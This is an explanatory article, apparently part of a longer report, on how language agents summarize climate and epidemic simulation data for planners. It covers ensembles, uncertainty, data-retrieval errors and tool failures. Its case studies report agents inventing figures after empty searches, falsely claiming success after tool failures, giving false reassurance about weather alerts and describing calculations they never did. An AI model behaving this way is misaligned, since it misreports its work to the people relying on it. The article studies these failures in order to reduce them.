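# Keeping language agents faithful when they summarize simulation data for nonexperts

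## Simulation output, ensembles and what a faithful summary is

Scientists use computer simulations to study weather, climate and epidemics. Public bodies use the results to decide how large to build a storm drain, how many hospital beds to keep free, or whether to order another round of vaccine. The results come as files of numbers that most of the planners cannot read. Until recently, a specialist wrote a report explaining them. Increasingly, the report is written by a language agent, which is a language model that takes several steps by itself, such as fetching data, running code and writing an answer. A town engineer can type a question in ordinary words and get a paragraph back.

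The agent's summary may be fluent but wrong. The agent may have opened the wrong file, made an arithmetic error, mistaken a chance fluctuation for a trend, or singled out one number because it makes a good sentence. An engineer who could spot such errors from the summary alone would probably not have needed the agent. The practical problem is to build agents whose summaries follow from the simulation and convey how much it leaves uncertain.

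### What a simulation produces

A climate model is a program that divides the atmosphere and ocean into a three-dimensional grid of boxes and calculates how temperature, wind, moisture and other conditions in each box change from one time step to the next. The size of the boxes determines which processes a model can calculate directly, according to *Framing, Context and Methods*, a chapter of the 2021 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Most clouds are smaller than a box, so modelers represent them with approximate formulas, and different groups choose different formulas.

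Simulation output is usually one value per variable, place and time. The values of one variable over space and time, such as daily rainfall, are called a field. To get a statement like "summers are getting drier" from a field, somebody has to choose the place, the months and the years to compare, and then do the calculation.

Epidemic models produce the same kind of table, and the tables grow quickly. *EpiNarrate* (Datta, Venkatramanan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for writing public health summaries, gives a moderate example with 5 scenarios, 3 outcomes, 4 population groups, 50 regions, 52 weeks and 23 quantiles (points on a probability distribution, such as its median). The product is about 3.6 million numbers, although the paper gives 1.6 million. Both totals are far too large to paste into a prompt, so an earlier step has to select and condense the data before the language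 model starts writing.

### Forecasts and projections

A weather forecast starts from the observed state of the atmosphere and tries to predict what will actually happen. According to *A range of outcomes* (Deser and Phillips, 2023), knowing the starting state helps predict the atmosphere for less than a few weeks, and El Niño, the recurring warming of the tropical Pacific, for one to two years.

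To simulate the 2050s, modelers assume a course of outside conditions, called a scenario, and calculate what would follow from it. For climate, the scenario is mostly a path of greenhouse gas emissions. The result is called a projection, and it is conditional on the scenario. *Climate projection*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, repeats the IPCC's definition, under which a projection rests on assumptions about society "that may or may not be realized".

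In the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, several teams simulate the same set of assumptions. A round might combine three booster policies (boosters for nobody, people over 65, or all ages) with either low or high immune escape by the virus. Each combination has its own curve of hospital admissions. If an agent reports one of these curves without its booster policy, it turns a projection into a forecast that none of the teams made.

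### Why modelers run ensembles

Small differences in the atmosphere grow. Deser and Phillips describe experiments in which modelers run the same model many times and change only the starting air temperature, by about 0.00000000000001 of a degree, roughly the size of the computer's rounding error. Within a month or so, the runs still share the same climate, but their weather is otherwise unrelated. One run might have a wet decade in the 2050s while another has a dry one. Fluctuations that a system produces by itself, without any outside change, are called its internal variability.

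A single run therefore shows one course of events out of many that the same model allows. To see others, modelers run an ensemble, a set of simulations of the same situation with different starting conditions, models or settings. Each simulation is called a member, and the spread is how much the members differ.

The meaning of the spread depends on what the modelers varied. With one model and many starting points, the spread reflects only internal variability, and averaging over many members brings out the forced response, the part of the change caused by outside conditions. According to Deser and Phillips, a handful of members may be enough for ocean heat content, while extremes of rain and temperature may need 20 to 30. In a perturbed-parameter ensemble, modelers keep one model and vary the numbers in its approximate formulas. A multi-model ensemble collects runs from different groups.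 The largest for climate is the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP). In its sixth phase, 28 modeling centers ran common experiments.

*Through the Eyes of the Experts* (Ault, 2025) compares the two main kinds of ensemble to throwing paper airplanes on a windy day. If a group of friends throw one plane each, the landing points scatter because of gusts and because everyone folds differently. If one skilled folder throws many identical planes, the remaining scatter is due to luck. The wind, which pushes all the planes the same way, stands for the greenhouse gases.

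### A town's summer rainfall

An invented example will serve from here on. An agent has data from ten climate models, one run each, all under the same emissions scenario. The change in a town's summer rainfall by the 2050s, in percent, comes out as follows:

−28, −21, −17, −12, −9, −6, −3, +2, +5, +11

The mean is −7.8 and the median −7.5. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is about 12 percentage points, which is larger in magnitude than the mean. Seven of the ten changes are negative.

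### Three reasons why projections differ

Climate scientists commonly sort the uncertainty of a projection into internal variability, differences between models and the choice of scenario, a scheme that Ed Hawkins and Rowan Sutton introduced in 2009. Lehner, Deser and colleagues (2020), in *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6*, write it as a sum of variances (a variance is the square of a standard deviation):

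T = M + I + S

T is the total, M is the variance between the forced responses of different models, I is the variance between runs of the same model, and S is the variance between the multi-model averages for different scenarios. The three variances do not add up exactly, because a model that warms strongly does so most under high emissions, but Lehner and colleagues note that more careful formulas give similar results.

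The three sources of uncertainty differ in whether they can be reduced. Better science will not remove internal variability, and more runs only measure it better. Differences between models come from modelers' choices, and better models could in principle shrink them. Progress has been slow, though, and Lehner told Ault that the spread of regional projections is "about the same" in the sixth phase of CMIP as it was in the third. The choice of scenario lies with society, and scientists don't assign probabilities to scenarios, so an average over several is no better a guess than any one of them.

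In the rainfall example, S is zero because all ten runs share a scenario. The remaining variance, about 147 (the square of 12.1), combines M and I. If reruns of a single model were known to have a standard deviation of 8 points, then 64 of the 147, or about 44 percent, would be due to chance, and the other 83 would reflect real disagreement between models. But with only one run per model, we can't separate the two from the ten numbers alone. The model at −28 may respond strongly to greenhouse gases, or its run may have happened to include a dry decade.

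This situation is common in real archives. *Uncertainty in wind and solar projections depends on global and regional climate* (2026) uses 31 combinations of global and regional models with one run each, and warns that every result combines the model's physical response with internal noise, which stayed substantial even in 10- and 20-year averages. Lehner and colleagues tested the older method of separating the two, which fits a smooth curve to a single run per model. For rainfall on a fine grid around 2050, it attributed 59 percent of the uncertainty to differences between models, compared with 34 percent when they used seven large single-model ensembles. Part of that gap may come from the different sets of models, but Lehner and colleagues expected a gap because at small scales the older method counts some internal variability as part of the model's response. An agent that describes the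 ten rainfall numbers by writing that "the models disagree about the physics" would make the same error.

The main source of uncertainty also depends on the question. For global temperature late in the century, it is the scenario. Lehner and colleagues found that the scenario stays unimportant for local rainfall in most places through 2100, and that internal variability alone made up over 70 percent of the uncertainty in winter precipitation near Seattle even at the end of the century. An agent therefore cannot use the same stock sentence about uncertainty in every answer.

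### Why seven in ten is not a 70 percent chance

Counting members gives a probability in one case, when a single model is run many times from different starting points. If 70 of 100 such runs come out dry, the chance of a dry outcome is about 70 percent in that model under that scenario. The real-world chance may differ if the model is wrong.

The ten models in the example form what Lehner and colleagues call an "ensemble of opportunity". The set contains whatever the modeling centers happened to build, not a random sample from a well-defined population of possible climates. The IPCC states that uncertainty about the models' response does not lend itself to a probability based on frequencies.

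Models also share formulas and some code, and the IPCC cites evidence that the more components two models share, the more alike their simulations are. If the three driest models in the example, at −28, −21 and −17, were variants of one program, counting them as a single model with a change of −22 would leave eight models, five with negative changes. With no difference in the climate itself, the share of negative changes would fall from 70 to 63 percent and the mean from −7.8 to about −4.3.

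Models also differ in quality. RealClimate (2021), a blog written by climate scientists, points out that for temperature the IPCC in effect screened the newest models against observed warming, and gave less weight to those whose sensitivity to carbon dioxide fell outside the range that other evidence supports. For most other variables, the IPCC weighted all models equally because it had no weighting method that works everywhere. To allow for the differences in quality, it described the range that holds the middle 90 percent of models as only "likely", which on its scale means a chance of at least 66 percent.

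A rough probability may be more useful to an engineer than none. Statisticians have methods for turning an ensemble into a probability, but these require explicit assumptions about how good and how independent the models are, so the result is a judgment that people can defend or challenge. Dividing seven by ten depends on the same assumptions, even though they are unstated.

### Faithful and accurate

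A summary is faithful if it states only what the data support and leaves out nothing that would change the reader's conclusion. It is accurate if its claims about the world are true. A summary can have either property without the other.

If an agent reports the ten rainfall changes correctly but all ten models misplace the summer storm track, the town may get wetter even though the summary was faithful to the simulations. Another agent might never open the data and make up a decline of 8 percent. If rainfall then happens to fall by 8 percent, the answer was accurate, but it gave the engineer no reason to believe it. Deser and Phillips point out that even with perfect physics, a single run need not match the observed record, because its random swings from decade to decade come at different times.

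Faithfulness is a more workable target for language agents than accuracy, because a checker can compare a summary with the data today, while the accuracy of a projection for the 2050s cannot be tested for decades. But a faithful summary should still disclose known problems with the data. If a dataset's publishers warn that some of its models warm too fast, an agent that averages all of them without mentioning the warning has left out something that would change the reader's conclusion.

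Faithfulness has three parts: correct claims, adequate coverage and honest uncertainty.

A claim is one checkable statement within an answer. Datta and colleagues set a strict test for numerical claims, which pass only if anyone can rerun a calculation on the data and get the stated value. This rules out invented figures and real figures with the wrong label, such as a winter change that the agent presents as a summer one.

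Coverage is the share of the important findings in the data that a summary reports. It needs to be measured separately because an agent can score well on correctness by making very few claims. In 2026, Datta and colleagues tested several systems on three rounds of COVID-19 projections and compared the results with the key points of the experts' own reports. In one round T5-Large, a small older model, made a single numerical claim. The claim was correct, so the summary scored 100 percent on correctness, but its coverage was zero. In another round OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a far stronger model though no longer a current one, made 13 numerical claims, all correct, and reached a coverage of 0.35. These figures are approximate because language models did the scoring, but the gap between correctness and coverage is too wide for scoring error to explain.

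Uncertainty deserves separate attention, though Datta and colleagues treat it as one more thing to cover. A summary can get every number right, mention every major finding and still leave the reader far too sure of the results.

The rainfall example shows how each part can fail. Suppose the agent writes:

> Summer rainfall in the town will fall by 7.8 percent by the 2050s.

The mean is correct to the decimal place, but the decimal suggests more precision than a spread of 12 points allows. Saying "will" also hides that the projection depends on a scenario and that three models project more rain. An engineer relying on this summary might size a reservoir for exactly this loss.

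> Climate models show that the town's summers could become up to 28 percent drier.

This is true of one model in ten. The opposite claim, "up to 11 percent wetter", is equally true and would lead the engineer to the opposite conclusion. Both sentences have correct numbers but fail on coverage, because each reports only one end of the ensemble's range.

> There is a 70 percent chance that the town's summers will become drier.

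Here the agent makes a claim that the data do not support, by treating the ten models as ten random draws. This may be the most dangerous of the three sentences, because it looks like a careful statement of uncertainty.

A faithful answer can be short. The agent could write that, under this emissions scenario, summer rain decreases by the 2050s in seven of ten climate models and increases in three. It could add that the changes range from 28 percent less rain to 11 percent more, with a middle value of about 8 percent less, and that some of the difference between models is probably due to chance.

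### The path of an answer

An answer passes through seven stages between the archive and the engineer: question, data retrieval, computation, choice of findings, wording, checking and reader. Most of the problems in the sentences above arose in the choice of findings and the wording, but problems can also arise much earlier.

The engineer's question, "Will our summers get drier?", leaves the agent to settle which months count as summer, which years stand for the 2050s, which past period to compare them with, and whether "drier" means less rain or drier soil. The agent then has to find the rainfall field for the right grid box, models and scenario in archives that hold many near-identical files. Some of these files are not projections. A reanalysis, for instance, reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a model, and its rainfall field looks much like any other.

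The agent then computes the result, either by writing its own code or by calling a tool, which is a tested program with defined inputs and outputs. If the code subtracts the future from the past instead of the past from the future, every sign flips, and 7.8 percent less rain across the ten models becomes 7.8 percent more. A wrong result like this, produced without an error message or any other sign of failure, is called a silent error. The agent's later steps may not correct it, even if they are flawless.

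The agent chooses which results to report and puts them into words. Good systems tie each statement to the data or computation behind it, which researchers call grounding. A checker, which may be a fixed program or another language model, can then review each claim before the answer appears. The errors it catches depend on what it compares the claims with. A checker that compares the text with the computed table will reject an invented number but miss the flipped signs, because the table has them too.

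Last comes the engineer, who reads "seven of ten climate models" and may well hear "a 70 percent chance" anyway.

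## Finding the right data, and what agents say when data are missing

The engineer's question, "Will our summers get drier?", contains none of the terms needed to search a climate archive. An agent has to choose the variable, scenario, models and members, and specify them in the archive's codes. A wrong choice often causes a silent error, because the wrong file is usually still valid.

### From a question to a file

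Most CMIP data are stored in the Earth System Grid Federation, a network of dozens of independently run data centers. Searching it requires exact codes, such as "pr" for rainfall and "ssp245" for one moderate emissions scenario. *CMIP-Forge* (Pantiukhin, Shapkin and colleagues, 2026) describes how a climate research agent of the same name finds these codes.

The archive has 1,313 variables, 132 models and 323 experiments (CMIP's word for sets of simulation conditions, including the scenarios). Listing them all in every prompt would be slow and expensive, so the agent writes a short phrase for each choice, such as "sea surface temperature". A search program compares the phrase with stored descriptions and shortlists codes with similar meanings. A language model picks the best match, and the program sends the chosen codes to the archive, which returns the available datasets. If the archive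 returns an error, the program stops the agent from using invented dataset details.

The archive's own descriptions were too terse for this kind of search, so Pantiukhin and colleagues had a language model rewrite all 1,768 as paragraphs of 200 to 260 words that distinguish each entry from others easily confused with it. They have not yet measured how often the search finds the right entry.

After finding the files, the agent still has to select the right region and period. It usually passes these choices to a tool as settings, or arguments. The tool will run without error even if the agent gives it the wrong decade.

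### Choosing the tool and getting the number right

*TerraBench* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents handle such requests. Its 403 tasks combine gridded climate and weather data, satellite images, maps and simulators of things like crop growth or traffic. Agents have 77 tools to choose from, and a reference solution often takes 50 to 60 steps. Each task gives some context and specifies precisely which numbers to return, so it is less open-ended than the engineer's question.

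Nguyen and colleagues score the route and the answer separately. For the route, they compare the agent's tool calls with those in a reference solution that people have checked. For the answer, they count how many of the requested values fall within a tolerance set for each one. If the correct rainfall change were −7.8 percent and the tolerance 1 point, −8.5 would pass and −10 would not. These are some of the results from June 2026, in percent:

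| Model | Right tools | Right arguments | Values within tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.4 | 52.3 | 22.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 35.4 | 39.7 | 21.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.3 | 51.3 | 15.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 35.6 | 46.9 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 30.2 | 47.2 | 5.9 |

Sonnet 4.6, the best model tested, got fewer than a quarter of the values right. It scored only 28.4 on a second measure that gives partial credit for near misses, so most of its wrong values were far off or missing.

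Nguyen and colleagues put the blame mainly on arguments and numbers. Among the tasks Sonnet 4.6 failed, 27.5 percent involved a wrong tool, while 84.6 percent involved a number outside the tolerance. Wrong arguments, such as the wrong dates, area or threshold, appeared in 69.5 to 96.8 percent of failed tasks, depending on the model. (The paper's abstract presents the 84 percent as a share of all numerical answers, but the chart it appears to come from counts failed tasks.)

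I would read the breakdown with some caution because the route scores measure similarity to one reference solution. GPT-5.5 matched far fewer of the reference tools than Sonnet 4.6 but produced almost as many correct values, and the uncertainty ranges of their answer scores overlap heavily. Across tasks, correct answers had a correlation of 0.36 with correct tools and only 0.19 with correct arguments. Some agents probably took another valid route. Others may have had the right number but lost credit for returning it in the wrong format, which weaker models did very often.

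The models are no longer current, and newer ones may well score higher. The gap between choosing the right route and giving the right answer matters more than the exact scores, because a reader who checks only that the agent used a rainfall tool will miss most of the errors.

### Data from the wrong place

Benchmarks measure how often agents fail, but they give little detail about what failures look like in daily use. The best source for that is *From FAIR to AWARE*, in which Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026) catalogue 28 incidents from four agents their group built and ran between 2023 and 2026. They included only incidents they could trace to a record, such as a session log or a code change. They warn against inferring failure rates from the counts, and the catalogue necessarily omits errors that nobody noticed.

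Two of the longest-lasting errors came from ClimSight, an agent that answers questions about local climate. The first was a mismatch in how longitudes are written. People usually write longitudes west of Greenwich as negative numbers, which puts Denver at about −105. Many global climate files instead count eastward from 0 to 360, which puts Denver at about 255. ClimSight searched such a file for the grid box nearest to the negative number. Since the file's longitudes start at 0, it picked a box near the Greenwich meridian. It would have answered a question about Denver using temperatures from around Valencia in Spain, which has nearly the same latitude.

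This error could affect any location in the Western Hemisphere and stayed in ClimSight's default code for about fourteen months. The program didn't crash, and the temperatures looked plausible. It also blended the temperatures of neighboring boxes by distance, as though the boxes were all close to the user.

The other error was simpler and lasted longer. For more than two years, ClimSight passed latitude and longitude in the wrong order when it looked up which species live near a site. Swapping Berlin's coordinates, for example, gives a point in the sea off Yemen. When one user asked about an inland garden, the species list included a deep-sea fish.

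The data listed a fish in a garden, which should have exposed the fault, but the language model explained that the fish "signals proximity to marine systems". People had read such answers several times without objecting, and the error was found only when somebody inspected the code. This is a reason not to ask a language model whether its data look reasonable, since it can fluently justify almost anything. A mismatch would be harder to explain away if a fixed rule compared each species' habitat with the site.

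Errors also arise in the search itself. PANGAEA-GPT, an agent for a large archive of environmental data, returned an ice core from Greenland when asked for one from Antarctica. When a user wanted underwater sound recordings from the Pacific, it correctly identified the archive's term for these, "passive acoustic monitoring", but 26 of the 28 datasets it returned were from the Weddell Sea off Antarctica, and the only clearly Pacific one was 27th on the list. A request for ocean measurements from 2019 returned good records from 2006. In all these cases the results looked expert because they matched the subject, but the agent had neglected the place or date.

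A correct request can still return the wrong data. CMIP-Forge kept copies of downloaded observations for reuse, labeled by variable, years and area but not by month. When a later request was for all months, the program returned a file that covered only June to August and reported success. That file became the observational baseline for a comparison of several climate models.

Other entries in the catalogue cover errors made after an agent has found the right file, such as averaging without area weights, using a land mask from another model, or mistaking a model's bias for climate change.

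### Ensembles that change along the way

Every file in an ensemble can be correct while the set is wrong. In one incident, an agent lost access to a high-resolution version of a model partway through an analysis. It substituted another version and recorded the change accurately in its log. The ensemble no longer had the same models the study had started with, and someone had to read the log afterwards to find out.

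Kuznetsov and colleagues do not name the models involved, but Pantiukhin and colleagues published a session with a similar substitution, and its numbers illustrate what such a change can affect. The session asked whether a weaker Atlantic Ocean circulation would protect northwestern Europe from some of the coming winter warming. The agent chose three models that reproduced past ocean temperatures well, including HadGEM3-GC31-MM. The archive lacked one of the temperature files the agent needed from that model, so the agent switched to HadGEM3-GC31-LL, a lower-resolution version.

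Under high emissions, the difference between winter warming in northwestern Europe and in the world as a whole came out as follows, in degrees Celsius:

- HadGEM3-GC31-LL: −0.91
- MPI-ESM1-2-HR: +0.03
- AWI-CM-1-1-MR: +0.52

The mean is −0.12, a very slight protective effect that comes entirely from the substitute model. The other two models average about +0.28, which means Europe warms faster than the world. Pantiukhin and colleagues reported all three values and concluded that there was no reliable protection, so the substitution did not undermine their conclusion. An agent that reported only the mean would have given an answer whose sign depended on the substitute for a missing file.

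Some substitutions matter less. In the same study, the agent also replaced one ensemble member of a model called CESM2 with another. Two such runs differ only through internal variability, so either will do for many purposes. An agent needs to know which kind of substitution it is making, and it should tell the reader about both kinds.

In another incident, a regional study started with ten models, including three high-resolution versions chosen because they represent the region's mountains. The data retrieved in a follow-up session came from the standard-resolution counterparts of all three, but the agent still presented the result as "the ten selected models". It mentioned smaller substitutions in footnotes, which probably made matters worse, because a reader who sees minor changes disclosed will assume there were no major ones.

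If the engineer's town lay at the foot of a mountain range, this could defeat the purpose of the selection, because a coarse model flattens the mountains that force moist air to rise and drop its rain. The agent would still report "ten climate models", and all ten files would open without errors.

### What AWARE asks of data producers

Many of these datasets already met the FAIR principles, a widely used standard for making scientific data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Kuznetsov and colleagues argue that FAIR still relies on a human who can fill gaps with judgment or contact the data's producers. They propose that producers attach a machine-readable contract to each version of a dataset, with five properties abbreviated AWARE. The table pairs each property with an incident that they think calls for it.

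| Property | What the producer supplies | Incident |
|---|---|---|
| Actionable | Access and license terms that a program can handle without a person clicking through a web page | ClimSight's access token expired during a run, and a set of projections silently dropped out of its analyses |
| Well-described | Checked names, units, calendars, coordinates and coverage | The Greenland ice core returned for Antarctica |
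| Auditable | A fixed version with a checksum, a record of its origin, and rules for substitutions | The substitution that changed an ensemble's composition |
| Recipe-equipped | A tested program that loads and handles the data correctly | The temperatures from the wrong continent |
| Epistemically labelled | A statement of what kind of data these are and what they can be compared with | The ten-model ensemble that lost its high-resolution members |

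The contracts would very likely have prevented the longitude errors, provided that ClimSight had used the producer's loading program instead of its own. The swapped coordinates are harder to prevent, because the error was in the agent's request rather than the data. A contract could state that latitudes run from −90 to 90. That would catch Denver's swapped latitude of −105, but Berlin's swapped coordinates are a valid point on the map. Kuznetsov and colleagues therefore also call for plausibility checks on the agent's side.

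Some experimental support comes from commercial databases. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models search a business directory by department. The directory accepted at least eighteen department names, but its description gave only one as an example. All 88 attempts used a name the directory did not recognize. When the researchers added the accepted names to the tool's machine-readable definition, none of 89 attempts did. The researchers are affiliated with the company whose platform they used. A list of department names is also much easier to write than a rule about which climate datasets are comparable. Still, the result suggests that some retrieval errors depend far more on how a producer describes the data than on which model searches them.

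The main demand on producers would be expert time. Pantiukhin and colleagues rewrote 1,768 descriptions just to cover the names of variables, experiments and models, and part of that work was guessing facts the producers could have stated themselves. Language models can draft the entries, but someone with scientific judgment has to review and update them and settle disputes. Loading programs also add a security burden, because an agent that runs code shipped with a dataset needs some assurance that nobody has tampered with the code.

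Kuznetsov and colleagues want permanent budgets for the work, because research grants rarely pay for data management. They expect archives to recover part of the cost by answering fewer repeated questions from users. Current practice is far from the goal. In a survey they cite of 4,041 papers describing datasets (Giner-Miguelez, Gómez and Cabot, 2025), only 8 percent of the papers stated limits on how far the data generalize.

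The contracts would also have a drawback for users. Agents that follow them strictly may have to refuse datasets with incomplete contracts, including some that a specialist could use safely. This could especially affect field observations, many of which follow no common convention. Kuznetsov and colleagues propose a trial in which the same agent, with the same model and tools, works once with ordinary FAIR data and once with AWARE data. It would measure silent errors, the quality of refusals and the effort of writing the contracts. Until someone runs this trial, the case for AWARE rests on plausible arguments and a collection of incidents.

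### "Nothing found" and "not checked"

Suppose the engineer also asks whether the town has flooded before, and the agent gets an empty table from a disaster database. The town may never have flooded, but it's also possible that the database does not cover the town, the query used a term the database does not recognize, or the connection failed. The agent can say that it looked and found nothing only in the first case, because in the others it has not really checked.

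For a coastal city prone to storm surges, ClimSight's disaster lookup returned "no disasters recorded for this location" because the source had not linked its records to that place. The phrase appeared in answers, where a lay reader would take it to mean that the city was safe. In another case, a software update broke the tool that searches scientific papers. The program recorded each crash as a search with no results, so users read "no relevant documents found" when no search had taken place. Kuznetsov and colleagues later found 28 identical errors in the logs. In a third session, the climate data never arrived, and the agent wrote a fluent answer without them.

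Li and colleagues measured how agents respond to an empty result. In their business directory, a search for "vp" returned 28,417 people, while a search for "vice_president" returned none and gave no error. Across 94 test conversations that ended with such an empty result, the agents tried another term in 12 percent and never recovered the data. In 41 percent, they told the user that no such records existed, though often with some hedging, and in 12 percent they invented a figure. One agent answered that "5 to 7 million engineers work at US companies" after its search returned nothing.

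Hedging is better than a flat denial, but it leaves the user to work out what went wrong with less information than the agent had. In science the consequences can spread further, because a gap in a tool's response can become a scientific claim. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) calls this step "silent amplification." The paper audited 15 scientific tools and found that missing data or fields were the most frequent problem.

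### Weather alerts the model could not see

The mistake is most dangerous when the missing data are safety warnings. Kadharmoideen Fadurudeen, an independent researcher, tested a weather assistant called Stormwise during a flash flood in Tucson, Arizona. A version without access to official alerts said there were none, although the US National Weather Service had issued two.

*False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) tested whether this was a fluke by recording real alerts over four days in October 2026 and replaying them to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Of the 117 cases, each run under five conditions, 69 had an active alert, 32 were quiet cases from US locations with no alert, and 16 were outside the United States, where the service issues no alerts. An answer counted as false reassurance if it denied an alert or a hazard while an alert was active, and as a false alarm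 if it gave a severity rating above "none" in a quiet case.

| Condition | Alerts supplied | Prompt | False reassurance | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Yes | The assistant's normal prompt | 0% (0 of 66) | 0% |
| Alerts only | Yes | Neutral | 0% (0 of 69) | 87.5% |
| Blind | No | Neutral | 37.7% (26 of 69) | 96.9% |
| Blind with disclosure | No | Neutral, plus an instruction to admit that it cannot see alerts | 44.9% (31 of 69) | 100% |
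| Plain question | No | Only "What should I do to prepare in" the place | No guidance given | Not applicable |

The plain question also produced no false reassurance, but only because the model replied to every alert case by asking what the user was preparing for. The full system has three fewer cases because three of its calls failed.

The model gave no false reassurance when it had the alerts. Without them, it sometimes described calm conditions or said there was no immediate threat, which could be enough to keep somebody at home as a flood approaches, but it never flatly denied an alert as it had in Tucson. In another 19 of the 69 answers given without the alerts, it warned about a different hazard from the one in the alert.

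The disclosure instruction was meant to fix this, but it failed. The model usually did not follow it, disclosing its blind spot in only 12 of 69 answers. Another 31 answers gave false reassurance. Fadurudeen counted an answer that did both as a disclosure, so none of those 31 disclosed the blind spot. The rate of false reassurance rose from 37.7 to 44.9 percent with the instruction, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore gives no good reason to think the instruction did harm, though it does make a large benefit unlikely.

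An automatic count would have led to the opposite conclusion. Fadurudeen first searched the answers for telltale phrases, and by that measure the instruction cut false reassurance from 21.7 to 5.8 percent. He then labeled every answer by hand and found 57 cases, four of which the phrase search had caught.

On quiet days, the model tended to overstate risk. Given the same data as the full system but a neutral prompt, it rated 28 of 32 quiet cases as carrying some risk, though almost all of these ratings were "minor" and only one was "moderate". The blind model rated 15 of the 32 as moderate. It could not tell which days were quiet, so it overstated the risk on those days and understated it on others.

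Part of the difference came from one sentence in the normal prompt, which tells the model to say plainly when there are no active alerts and not to invent urgency. Adding that sentence to the neutral prompt cut false alarms from 87.5 to 31.3 percent. Removing it from the normal prompt had almost no effect, so something else in that prompt must work similarly.

This is a small study with several weaknesses. Fadurudeen built the assistant and labeled all the answers himself. His first round of labeling put false reassurance in the full system at 9.1 percent. He then drew up the final categories, and under these the rate fell to zero. He tested one model in one assistant. The 69 alert cases come from only 59 independent weather events, all in late October, with almost no tornado, tropical storm or heat alerts. His computer was asleep for 77 percent of the recording period and probably missed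 many short warnings.

I doubt that these problems account for the main contrast. On the 69 cases that both neutral prompts shared, the model gave false reassurance 26 times without alerts and never with them. The exact rates could easily differ for another model or in tornado season.

### When the model can see the failure

Instructions looked more promising in an earlier experiment, reported in *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026). It used 100 tasks in which a tool visibly fails, for example because an attachment is missing or a test program crashes. The model sees the user's request and the failure, then must reply. Six models answered each task twice under each of three sets of instructions, and people labeled all 3,600 replies.

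Given an ordinary request for an accurate and helpful answer, the models falsely claimed success in 22.8 percent of replies. Instructing them to disclose limitations and make no unsupported claims reduced the rate to 9.3 percent, and requiring them to fill in four fields (status, evidence, limitation and next action) reduced it to 0.8 percent. The share of useful replies rose from 74.9 to 98.8 percent, so the models did not avoid false claims by refusing to help.

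The simple instruction worked far better for some models than for others. False claims fell from 34 to 3 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, but only from 26.5 to 20.5 percent for Nvidia's Nemotron Super 3. With the four fields, no model's rate was above 2 percent.

The averages also depend on the kind of request. For the three models tested first, the rate of false claims was close to zero when the request was neutral or merely urgent, but reached 85 percent when the user demanded a choice that the missing data could not support. Requests to conceal the failure also produced many false claims. An engineer who writes "just tell me yes or no" may get a much less reliable answer than one who asks an open question. However, the tasks differed in subject as well as wording, so Zhu and colleagues cannot say how much the wording alone contributes.

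The instruction may have helped here and not with the weather alerts because these models received a visible sign of failure, while Fadurudeen's model just received no alerts. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) found that models detect visible failures much more often. He planted faults in the tools of six models, all older or smaller than the current leading ones. The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3 percent of runs when the tool returned an error message, but in only 58.8 percent when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8 percent of comparable runs without a fault, so some of those detections were probably luck. Asking two of the models to check every result left their detection of wrong values unchanged, at about 60 percent.

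But visibility cannot be the whole explanation, because the disclosure instruction itself made clear that Fadurudeen's model had no access to live alerts. Perhaps a standing remark in a prompt affects a model less than an error returned for a specific request. The required answer format may matter too. Stormwise's model had to return a main concern, a severity and a list of steps, with no field for missing data, whereas the most successful instructions in the other experiment included one. Nobody has tested either idea on the weather cases. The two studies also used different models and counted different errors, so their rates are not directly comparable.

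Zhu and colleagues tested only tasks in which the tool fails, so they did not measure whether the four fields make a model withhold good answers when the tool works. Fadurudeen's quiet days show that a cautious assistant can also be wrong.

### Making the gap visible

If visible failures are easier to report, one remedy is to make silent failures visible before the model starts writing. Stormwise marks locations outside the United States as unsupported and tells the model so, instead of passing on an empty list of alerts. Kuznetsov and colleagues suggest a delivery list for every request, stating what the agent asked for, what arrived and what is missing. One of their agents had drawn conclusions about daily heat extremes from monthly averages, which cannot show them. It now checks whether the required table exists before it answers.

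Software can flag a failed connection or a missing table, but it cannot always recognize a bad search. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) cites work by Sethi and colleagues in which an explicit error flag stopped agents from fabricating results after a tool failure. The paper points out that a search engine cannot raise such a flag because it cannot detect its own failure. The search for Pacific recordings returned a full page of results, nearly all from the wrong ocean, and no error message would have warned the agent. In cases like this, the agent has to compare the place and date of each result with the request.

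In *GroundEval* (2026), a method for testing agents, an agent that correctly says something did not happen gets full credit only if it searched the places where a record should have been. By that standard, ClimSight's "no disasters recorded" would not get full credit even if the city had never flooded.

An agent needs only one sentence to tell the engineer whether it found no floods or could not check. It can report a finding, such as "The database covers your town from 1950 onward and lists no floods." If the search failed, it can write "The flood database did not respond, so I could not check," and the engineer will know to look elsewhere before sizing the drain.

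## Computing the answer with code or validated tools

After the agent opens the right rainfall files, it still has to reduce many thousands of daily values to one figure for the town. It can write the figure from memory, as it writes any other word, or it can write a program, run it on the files and copy the result.

### Why numbers should come from a program

In one incident from the catalogue by Kuznetsov and colleagues, an agent told a user that an inland city was "approximately 392 kilometres from the nearest coastline". The data it had received did not include this distance, so the model supplied the number from memory. The number happened to be roughly right, but a reader could not have told it apart from the numbers that came from the data.

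If a model computes its answer with a program, anyone with the program and the files can rerun the calculation and see which months it averaged. This may matter more than any gain in accuracy. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 436 textbook problems, which they answered either in prose or by writing a short program that output the answer. For models that program well, the two methods scored within about 3 percentage points of each other. The strongest, GPT-5.5, got 97.6 percent right with code.

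In some problems, a particle's diameter depends on a correction that itself depends on the diameter, so the solver has to repeat the calculation until the answer settles. Models working in prose also often stopped after one round or only wrote that more were needed. Prose also lets a model claim a calculation it never did. Ran and colleagues cite an earlier test in which GPT-4o described working through a series expansion but had reached its answer by rough judgment. When models had to run code, faked calculations were rare and came only from smaller models.

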